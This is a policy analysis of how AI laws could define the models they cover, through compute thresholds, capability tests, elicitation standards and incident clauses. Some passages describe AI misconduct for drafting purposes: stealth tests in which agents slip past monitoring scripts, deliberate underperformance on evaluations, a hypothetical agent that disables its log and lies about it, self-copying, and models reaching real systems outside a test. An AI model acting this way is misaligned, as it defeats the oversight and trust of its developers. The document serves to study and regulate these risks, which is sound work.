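On this estimate, performance that would have taken 10²⁶ operations when the order was signed now takes about 5 × 10²⁴, which is between the figures for K2 and K3. Most of the models behind the estimate came out before 2024, and research of this kind usually measures how well models predict text, so the exact figure of 19 is not reliable. The comparison between V3 and Llama suggests that it is not wildly high.

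The limit is partly defensible because it covers very large models, where new capabilities usually appear first. This is because the companies with the most compute also benefit from better methods. The law institute suggests that the delay before cheaper models gain a capability gives people time to understand it and prepare defences. On CAISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American models. That is enough time to fix known software flaws, but probably not to rebuild a country's hospital networks. The law also does nothing about the cheaper models when they arrive.

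### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Part of a model's ability comes from improvements developers make after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

They would nevertheless count only pre-training. Fine-tuning, they say, usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it every time is impractical. The practical point still has some force, but the 1 per cent figure is from 2024, before developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason. In that kind of training the model writes out its own trial answers. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes six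 more. If Moonshot AI had K3 write and learn from 2 trillion tokens, this would add

8 × (104 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Adding it to a pre-training run of 9.7 × 10²⁴ would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the European limit. Whether K3 counts as a model with systemic risk could therefore depend on a rule about which compute to include.

The EU's rule would include it, as would the July text of the FRONTIER Act. A recital to the AI Act counts all the computation used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. This is the better rule now, despite the extra record-keeping, because otherwise a developer could move a growing share of its training out of the count.

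### Models that other companies modify

The counting rules also work well when a developer starts from its own existing model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European guidelines, explains that anything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run counts as part of the same model, even after release, so a company that keeps extending an old model cannot restart the count by renaming it.

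A different rule applies to a company that modifies another company's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. The Commission wanted to spare the many businesses that adapt models for their own purposes, and a third is certainly high enough for that. For K3, the threshold would be about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than K2's entire pre-training compute.

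A threshold of a third of the original training compute is far too high to test whether someone has changed what a model can do. Fine-tuning K3 on 10 million tokens, enough for thousands of examples, takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a millionth of K3's training compute, yet it may be enough to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Outside companies also add skills to models, as Applied Compute did when it trained a coding agent on top of K3.

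If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original is a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. For a model the size of K3, these correspond to about 5 trillion and 50 billion tokens of further training. The threshold is thus a hundred times lower for the less risky class of model, which makes sense as a guess at the original's compute but not as an indication of how dangerous the modification is.

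### Distillation and compute spent on answers

Distillation makes compute an even less reliable measure of capability, because the student model benefits from the teacher's training, which isn't counted toward the student's total. New York's lawmakers had a clause on distillation but removed it. The European rule covers a little of the gap by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters generates 1 trillion tokens to train a student. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them takes 10²⁴ operations. If the student's own training takes another 10²⁴, its total is 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the limit. That total excludes the teacher's training, which might have taken 10²⁶ operations.

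A drafter could add the teacher's training compute to the student's. That would cover distillation but also many harmless small models, because ordinary training data now contains a lot of text generated by large models. The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to derive a smaller model from a larger one, such as pruning, which removes the least important parameters, and quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. With these methods, it is at least clear which model the new one came from. When the original provider prunes or quantises its own model, the European guidelines seem to treat the result as part of the same model.

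No counting rule covers the compute that a model uses to answer. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they can write more before answering, and agents do better when they can make more attempts. The government testers allowed K3 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network. Even if K3 had written every one of them, this would have taken only

2 × (104 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

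which is about 1/500,000 of the estimate for its training. With a hundredth of the budget K3 would hardly have got as far. Adding this compute to the trigger would not help, since the amount is so small and the user decides it, often long after the developer has finished. A law can deal with it only in the conditions of a test, by saying how many tokens the tester must allow.

### Limits relative to the leading model

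A compute trigger could be set relative to the largest training run to date instead of at a fixed level. For example, it could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in that run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above a fixed trigger would grow faster each year. The steady number would suit an agency with a small staff.

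The problem with the relative rule is that the limit would rise while the compute needed for a given capability fell. If the limit starts at 10²⁶ and better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year, the limit would have to fall to 1.6 × 10²⁵ after two years to keep covering models of the same ability. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the relative rule would instead raise it to 1.6 × 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. The models that dropped out of coverage in the second year would be much more capable than those covered at the start.

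Heim and Koessler say it is not obvious whether the limit should be raised or lowered over time. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Evidence that the covered models are safe is a reason to raise it, and so is a growing number of small companies with training runs above it. Society may also get better at defending itself, so a model that was dangerous in 2024 might not be in 2028. Regulators should find out whether this has happened, but under a relative rule they would assume it.

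The trigger would also be hard to apply in practice, because a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they often keep secret. A rival could also change that figure during the developer's own run.

Heim and Koessler discuss a more refined measure, effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the methods. A run of 10²⁵ operations with methods five times as efficient as an older standard would count as 5 × 10²⁵. This would track capability much better than a raw count, but Heim and Koessler conclude that efficiency is too hard to measure for effective compute to serve as a first filter.

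### Cost floors and tests of the developer

A cost floor exempts cheap training runs. DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's training at about $5.6 million, which works out to roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. At that price a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $170 million, so the $100 million floor in the original New York act would have exempted no run of that size or larger. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $17 million and would fall below the same floor. As prices fall, a floor would exempt more of the cheap, capable models that a compute limit already tends to miss.

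A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues instead that the trigger should be a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or on compute, and that the rules should mostly concern how the company behaves. This trigger would cover a large developer whatever mix of pre-training, distillation and inference compute it used, even if it kept a model for its own staff. An auditor can check spending from the accounts, and the company would gain nothing by stopping a training run just below a compute limit.

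A test based on the developer suits duties that belong to a company, such as guarding its weights or protecting employees who report problems. It works less well when the danger comes from the model itself. Once K3's weights are public, a ten-person firm can retrain it, and that firm would fall below any plausible spending threshold. The test would also cover a large company's spelling checker, so lawmakers would still have to specify which of the company's models need attention.

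The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) advised California's working group on frontier models to combine compute thresholds with exemptions, tiers of duties and more than one definition. Most current texts combine compute with company size. A dispute this autumn showed that how they join the two conditions matters a good deal.

### The October 2026 dispute over a 10²⁵ limit

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations an acceptable start but said it might miss some powerful models. In June 2026 the company proposed a lower threshold in a framework for federal law. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, in The Next Web, reports that the framework would apply to models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and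 development. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act, it would cover a company that spends billions on AI research and development but doesn't sell anything.

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to its compute limit of 10²⁵ operations. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces a post in which he asked whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier and said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes) reports that on 30 November he argued that the leading models now use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed limit, and that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals.

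Sacks is right that 10²⁵ no longer marks the frontier. At DeepSeek's price, a start-up could reach it for $17 million. But a hundredfold gap in compute can mean a much smaller gap in ability. K3 is probably within a factor of two or three of 10²⁵, and in the simulated attack it got about 60 per cent as far, on average, as the best American models. On the forecast for the end of 2028, a limit of 10²⁵ would cover only about twice as many models as a limit of 10²⁶.

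Sacks's point about start-ups depends on whether the bill kept the framework's test of company size. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. Sacks has a strong case if the bill dropped the size test. If the bill kept it, a company with $50 million in revenue and a $17 million training run is exempt, and the bill could reach most of Silicon Valley only if spending $1 billion on AI became common.

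Safety advocates criticised the same draft as too weak, but their objections had little to do with compute. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Cimino's reply addressed four criticisms, none about the compute limit. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

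The two sets of critics partly had different duties in mind. The burden of a low limit depends on what a developer must do when a model exceeds it. If the developer only has to notify an agency and run some standard tests, a limit of 10²⁵ operations adds little burden and reduces the risk of missing a model like K3. If the developer must also pay for outside evaluators and a full safety programme, that limit is much harder to defend for a company with one modest model. A bill could apply the first set of duties to every developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations and reserve the rest for large companies or for models that do well on dangerous tasks. It would still miss a small firm that distils a strong model with 10²⁴ operations, and lowering the limit far enough to include that firm would cover a large part of the industry.

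## Writing a capability trigger

A bill that reserves its heavier duties for models that do well on dangerous tasks must define "doing well". The drafter must choose five things, each of which limits the next: the harm, the task that stands for it, who or what to compare the model with, the level of success, and the help allowed.

### The five choices

A legislature that wants to cover offensive cyber capability should first name the harm it is worried about, because the phrase could mean anything from guessing passwords to disabling a power grid. It might worry, for example, that a person with no hacking skills could use a model to take over a hospital's network and demand a ransom. A model that only helps experts find software flaws a little faster would then be outside the law's purpose.

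Nobody can test a model on a working hospital, so the task has to be a substitute. A simulated network like the one UK AISI built is a closer substitute than a single software flaw.

It is easy to overlook what a new model should be compared with. An unskilled attacker already has search engines, free attack programs and other AI models. If the law counts only what a new model adds to all of these, every release may add very little, even as attackers become far more capable over several years. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares a model with a world without generative AI, and one of Anthropic's thresholds assumes access only to the best models of 2023. The disadvantage is that testers have to recreate conditions that no longer exist.

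The level of success that a trigger requires should depend on the harm it is meant to prevent. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators can confuse the quality they care about with the number they use to measure it. The average number of steps completed is convenient, but an attacker who always stops at step 17 of 32 may never get as far as demanding a ransom. The share of attempts that end in full control is a closer measure of the harm.

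The help allowed includes tools, attempts, tokens and human hints, and whether the developer's safeguards are on. The definition should fix all of these.

A drafter who has made these choices can express them in four main ways.

### A score on a named test

The simplest wording names a test and a pass mark. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly a pass mark can become outdated. It collected 240 projects that human professionals had completed, in a median of 11.5 hours, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

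A drafter who wanted to cover agents that could replace freelancers might have set the limit at 10 per cent, four times the best score at the time. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Hacking scores have risen quickly too. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on such an exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November.

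An old pass mark may still be right if the harm begins at that level. It loses its meaning if the drafter chose it only because it was just above the best model's score at the time.

Naming a test also makes the law dependent on whoever runs it. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their projects private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents a developer from checking its own position in advance. Their evaluators judge each result as a whole, because detailed marking schemes sometimes passed work that fell short of professional standards. The evaluators agreed more than 94 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability, because two people who each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree 95 per cent of the time. Agreement on better agents, whose work is harder to judge, would be more informative.

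### Performance equal to a reference model

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 took this form, although no model of the kind it used as a reference came out in 2024. The clause could also have missed a small model that was excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else, because it refers to benchmarks of "general performance" (the text is reproduced in *Legal Considerations*).

A cyber clause could avoid both problems by naming an existing model and a relevant task, such as "performs at least as well on the simulated network as Claude Mythos Preview". The clause would still have to specify the version and the test conditions, because a later version with the same name did twice as well.

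The main advantage of a reference model is that the limit can still be applied when the test changes. If a harder simulation replaces the old one, testers can run the reference model on it and use its score as the new pass mark, as long as someone has kept the model's weights.

### Improvement in what a person can do

The third form of trigger is based on how much more a person can do with the model than without it, which researchers call uplift. Executive Order 14110 applied this form to weapons with the phrase "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts." Uplift is closely related to the harm regulators want to prevent, but testing it properly requires an experiment on people.

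Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

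Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group managed to grow cells (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group), though chance could explain this gap too. The AI group also got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

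If a law had covered models that "double a novice's chance of success", this trial could not have shown whether the models of mid-2025 qualified, because the range includes both a doubling and a slight reduction. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish. So few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent would take roughly 250 people in each group, assuming the usual one-sided 5 per cent test and 80 per cent chance of finding the effect.

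Two other details are awkward for a drafter. After the trial, but before they knew which samples came from which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original. That was reasonable in research, but an official could hardly do the same when a company's legal status depended on the result. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case, because users with more practice or better tools might get more from a model.

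Measuring uplift is more useful in biology than in hacking, because a person still has to handle the cells. Both groups in the biology trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the simulated network attack, the model does all the work, so a novice's chance of success is close to the model's own. A legislature worried about hospital networks can therefore test the model alone, without running an uplift trial.

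### A general description left to a regulator

The executive order uses a general description, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk", and leaves the technical conditions to the Department of Commerce. *Legal Considerations* argues that statutes typically use broad wording and that specific tests are better suited to regulations, because an agency has more expertise than a legislature and can change them more easily.

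The weakness is that the description has little effect until the regulator acts. During the order's fifteen months in force, developers had only its temporary compute figures to apply. A cyber statute could reduce this risk with a default test that applies until the agency replaces it. It should also expressly authorize the agency to define the term, because US courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

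### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

California's SB 53 goes further and leaves the description to the companies. It requires each large developer to publish the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not set those thresholds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and both specify the comparison unusually well:

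- For known weapons, the question is whether a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.
- For new weapons, the question is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026.

The third threshold covers AI systems in high-stakes settings that could sabotage their developer's work. The fourth covers the automation of research, and a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The fourth is also met if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. If a normal year made training 9 times as effective, a year at the doubled pace would make it 81 times (9²) as effective.

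These descriptions are careful, but Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. "Significantly help" is not defined by a number, so two companies could disagree about whether the results of the Hong trial meet it. The table of thresholds also has no entry for cyberattacks, so it would not help the legislature in the hospital example.

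The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI based this assessment on internal tests and expert judgement.

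A legislature could usefully borrow OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out", because it makes poor testing count against the developer. But OpenAI also decides how much doubt is too much. The equivalent statute would presume that the law covers a model unless its developer shows otherwise, and an outside body would judge the evidence.

For legal compliance, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a different kind of definition, based on the compute thresholds in legislation. It says that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds.

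### Google's "instrumental reasoning" levels

Google's current framework resembles the others in most respects. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps people carry out major cyberattacks so much that Google would expect more severe harm than in a world without generative AI. The definition specifies a harm and a comparison but no task or score. Google's separate "alert thresholds", which can draw on test results and expert opinion, are meant to give warning before a model reaches a level.

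The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also contained two levels of a rarer kind, based on how well a model does instrumental reasoning, which means working out what steps would serve a goal. A model reached Level 1 if its instrumental reasoning gave it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reached Level 2 if Google could not detect or rule out that risk even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

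Level 2 therefore depended on the monitor as well as the model. A company could move a model out of Level 2 by building a better monitor, or into it by switching to a worse one. That makes sense for deciding on safeguards, but it would be strange in a law meant to classify models by capability.

Google called both levels illustrative and set no criteria for acceptable risk. In April 2026 it replaced them with a single "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. The new definition keeps the wording of Level 1 almost unchanged.

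Google's definition still begins with "instrumental reasoning abilities", but Google explains its two components by what a model can do. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, and stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight. The tests are also behavioural, and Google could run the same ones if the definition left out the words "instrumental reasoning". *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* describes five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. A tester could, for example, leave a monitoring script in an agent's workspace and see whether the agent found it and completed a forbidden task without setting it off. None of the leading models of the time reached a concerning level.

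The paper argues that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). A model that passes may still be unable to cause such harm, since getting past one simple script is much easier than getting past a company's full defences. The argument from failure also assumes that the model tried to pass, which is an especially risky assumption in a test of stealth. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance even in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

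*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a team member at the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the new level but calls its definition "notably vague" and objects that Google has not made clear which tests determine whether a model has reached it. The criticism is fair, and naming the sixteen tests and a pass mark would largely answer it.

OpenAI has been more cautious about this kind of capability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI places deliberate underperformance and bypassing safety mechanisms in a separate group of research categories, for risks it does not yet understand or cannot yet test well enough.

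### Three clauses applied to four models

The legislature worried about hospitals could draft its trigger as an input, a behavioural or a mechanistic clause:

- **Input:** "This Act covers any model whose developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it."
- **Behavioural:** "This Act covers any model that takes full control of an unfamiliar simulated hospital network in at least 2 of 20 attempts, with its safeguards off, a standard command line, up to 100 million tokens per attempt and no human help."
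- **Mechanistic:** "This Act covers any system in which a language model plans actions and issues commands to a computer in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next."

Four invented models show where the clauses go wrong.

Alder is large but weak. Its developer built it with outdated methods, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and it never completes the attack. The company sells it as an office assistant that can run commands.

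Birch is small and strong. It took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and succeeds in 9 attempts out of 20. Its developer has published the weights without any agent software.

Cedar is a distilled model that customers get as part of a coding agent. Its developer used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to produce it, including those for generating the training data with a larger model. Cedar succeeds in 5 of 20 attempts.

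Dogwood took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It never succeeds with a standard command line, but it succeeds in 8 out of 20 attempts with a kit of attack programs that anyone can download. Its developer has also published only the weights.

An unskilled attacker could use any of these except Alder to take over a network, so the law should cover the other three.

| Model | Should the law cover it? | Input clause | Behavioural clause | Mechanistic clause |
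|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (large, weak) | No | Wrongly covers it | Correct | Wrongly covers it |
| Birch (small, strong) | Yes | Misses it | Correct | Misses it |
| Cedar (distilled) | Yes | Misses it | Correct | Correct |
| Dogwood (strong only with tools) | Yes | Correct | Misses it | Misses it |
| Errors | | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The input clause gives the right result for Dogwood only by luck, since training compute is unrelated to the attack kit. The mechanistic clause gives the right result for Cedar only because of how the developer packaged it. Anyone could put Birch or Dogwood in a loop in an afternoon. The legislature could extend the clause to any model that could run in such a loop, but it would then cover all four models and nearly every other modern language model. The word "plans" changes none of these results, and lawyers could dispute its meaning.

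The behavioural clause misses Dogwood because it allows too little help. Allowing any public tool would fix this, but the clause could then wrongly cover Alder. If the kit can exploit common flaws by itself, a simple script that runs the kit's programs in order might succeed in 2 attempts out of 20. Alder might also succeed twice with the kit without contributing anything.

The clause could solve this problem by requiring at least 3 more successes out of 20 than the same tools achieve without the model. Alder's margin would be zero and Dogwood's would be 6. Birch and Cedar would have margins of at least 7 and 3, provided the kit did not make them worse. The clause would then classify all four correctly, though a margin of 3 in 20 could easily be luck, and Cedar only just reaches it.

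These cases are deliberately hard. The input clause would do better on a typical list of leading models, since most of them are both large and strong. It also has the advantage that it can be applied before training begins.

### Deception and loss of control

Network intrusion leaves an obvious result, because the attacker either controls the network or does not. Deception is harder to define by behaviour, and SB 53's incident clause on "deceptive techniques" does not settle whether the model must intend to mislead. A version in observable terms could read:

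> A critical safety incident occurs when, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, a frontier model
> (a) without permission from an authorised person, switches off, alters or bypasses a control or monitoring system that its developer has listed as a protection against catastrophic risk; and
> (b) during the same task, deletes or falsifies a record of that act, or makes a statement about it that contradicts information the model had already received.

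In the earlier example, a coding agent stops its own activity log and then tells its supervisor that logging is normal. An investigator would check the command history for (a) and, for (b), what the agent had received before it made the statement. Neither check requires deciding what the agent intended. If the computer had replied "logging stopped", the agent's statement contradicts that reply and the developer has to report the incident. If the reply was an ambiguous error code, the developer does not have to report it.

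The list of controls replaces SB 53's requirement that the episode demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. Large developers already have to publish how they reduce catastrophic risks, so most of their list should already exist. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but need not publish a framework, so they would have to write the list.

The redraft no longer covers some kinds of deception. A model can deliberately fail a hacking test without switching anything off or making a false statement. SB 53's wording may well cover this, because a hacking test is not designed to elicit deception. The redraft also doesn't cover a model that truthfully reports three changes to a program but leaves out a fourth. And a model could get an engineer's permission to turn off the monitor by lying about a software fault. A drafter could close this last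 gap by not counting permission that the model obtained through a false statement.

The redraft also loses the distinction between concealment and carelessness. It would treat a model that overlooked the message that logging had stopped the same way as one that was hiding something. The difference matters because clearer messages might fix the first model, whereas the second might do the same thing elsewhere. After the report, an investigator could replay the task many times with small changes. Concealment is the better explanation if the model gives false reports mainly when the log would have exposed a forbidden action, while carelessness is more likely if it gives them just as often when there is nothing to hide.

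The redraft is therefore better suited to a duty to report than to a penalty. Under SB 53 a developer normally has 15 days to report an incident, and an unnecessary report takes up some staff time. An order to withdraw a model on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

SB 53 also lists "loss of control" as an incident if it causes death or injury, but does not define the term. Observable signs would include a model continuing to act after an authorised person has told it to stop, or starting copies of itself on computers it has no permission to use. These signs would not reveal a gradual loss of control, in which staff come to rely on a system so heavily that nobody tries to stop it.

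Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings addresses part of this problem. It covers systems that a company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for "subterfuge". An auditor can check access from the permission settings without assessing subterfuge. A statute could cover any system that can change its developer's training code or safety tests without a person approving each change. That would include many harmless systems, but the regulator would know about the covered systems before an incident.

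## Testing whether a model meets the definition

A trigger can specify the task, the pass mark and the help allowed, but the result still depends on the tester. A tester who uses poor prompts or allows too few attempts can place a dangerous model below the limit while reporting the results truthfully. Export control officials faced a simpler version of this problem when buyers could improve a product after the sale, and some of their solutions also apply to AI.

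### Rating goods by what they could become

In 2000 US officials rated a computer as its maker shipped it. GAO gives the example of a machine with four processor slots and only one processor. If each processor is rated at 4,000 MTOPS, the machine is far below the 12,300 MTOPS limit that officials had announced in 1999 for civilian buyers in China. But a buyer who filled the other three slots with uncontrolled processors would have 16,000 MTOPS, by simple addition. One option was to rate computers by their attainable performance, which would have given the machine its full four-processor rating from the start.

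Supporters argued that the standard would prevent buyers from upgrading a machine past the limit without the government's knowledge. Critics doubted that officials could apply it consistently, and pointed out that users could install next-generation chips, so an official who counted slots in 2000 could not know what the machine would be able to do in 2002. The same problem arises with AI models, because people keep writing new tools and prompts for years after a release.

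The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), under which 35 states coordinate restrictions on missile exports, already assesses the performance a system could attain. Its strictest category covers rockets and drones capable of carrying at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A rocket that carries 800 kilograms for 250 kilometres may well fly more than 300 kilometres with a load of only 500 kilograms. Under the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), governments reviewing an export therefore take account of the ability to trade off range and payload.

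To work out range, officials assume full tanks, the best trajectory and no wind, and for a drone they count the one-way distance. They disregard operational restrictions and the reach of data links, so a surveillance drone with enough fuel to fly 400 kilometres has a range of 400 kilometres even if its operator loses radio contact after 150. The Annex also defines an item as "capable of" a purpose if it is suitable for that purpose, whether or not anyone has configured or modified it accordingly. A drafter could copy that definition into an AI statute almost unchanged.

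Engineers can calculate a rocket's maximum range from its design, but nobody can calculate what a model would do with the best possible prompt. Testers have to search for that prompt, and they can't tell how much capability they have missed.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, has dealt with products whose performance the maker has deliberately limited. Frequency changers control the speed of a motor by altering the frequency of its electricity supply. Factories use them for ordinary machinery, and enrichment plants use them to spin uranium centrifuges. The group's dual-use list controls frequency changers that operate at 600 hertz or more, with further conditions on power and precision. A maker can sell the same hardware with software that holds it below 600 hertz, so the list also controls software and encryption keys specially designed to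 release the locked performance. Under the European Union's version of the entry, a locked unit is not controlled if the owner would have to return it to the manufacturer to remove the lock, or would need controlled software or a controlled key to do so.

A model's safeguards are a similar lock. Under the European test, Kimi K3's safeguards should not count, because anyone with its weights can retrain the model to remove them without needing permission.

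The export rule would count a closed model's safeguards in the developer's favour, but an AI law usually should not. If the law's trigger is meant to make developers install safeguards, counting existing ones would leave a developer that already had them outside the law and able to remove them. The tester should therefore switch the safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

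### How much elicitation to require

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Researchers have measured gains from each:

- In 2024 Palisade Research, a non-profit, reached 95 per cent on a set of school-level hacking exercises with simple prompting, ordinary tools and several attempts. Two earlier teams had reported 29 and 72 per cent. The teams used different models, so elicitation explains only part of the gap.
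- UK AISI found in March 2026 that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on its simulated attacks by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off.
- Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) had a DeepSeek model repair real software faults. It repaired 15.9 per cent with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts.
- METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, found in 2024 that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised its success on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's own improvements to the program around the model added 8 points, which chance could explain.

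Repeated attempts help only if someone can pick out the successful one. Identifying a correct software repair takes a good set of tests, but a successful intrusion is obvious to the hacker.

If a law required testers to find the best performance a model could possibly give, they would never finish. They could not rely on stopping when extra effort no longer helped, since UK AISI's results were still improving at the largest budget. A better standard is the effort that the feared attacker could make. For a criminal gang extorting a hospital, that might mean a few weeks' work, any tool free to download and tens of thousands of dollars in computing. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the standard should also include fine-tuning, because the gang could then do that too. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way before releasing their weights in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger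 one for biology and cyberattacks to estimate how dangerous an outsider could make it, and found that it still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model.

The tester should also be free to choose how to divide the token budget among attempts. A clause that allows 20 attempts of 100 million tokens each permits 2 billion tokens in all, but some models might do better with 200 attempts of 10 million. As in the range-and-payload problem, a rule that fixes one combination of attempts and tokens per attempt can miss a model that is dangerous at another.

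METR's experience with GPT-4 suggests that an outside tester may elicit less capability from a model than its developer can. A statute could reduce this gap by requiring the developer to share its best prompts and tools, along with the highest score it has obtained. Users may still find better methods later, so a cautious drafter would set the threshold score somewhat below the level at which harm begins.

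Strong elicitation with the safeguards off is also risky. In four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. A law that requires such tests should therefore require the tester to confirm that the test network is isolated from the internet before the model starts.

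### What a score can settle

Suppose a law covers any model that succeeds at 50 per cent or more of a class of tasks, and a model succeeds at 46 out of 100. The tasks in the test are a sample of those it might face, so its true rate could be higher or lower. The usual 95 per cent interval is

0.46 ± 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.46 ± 0.10,

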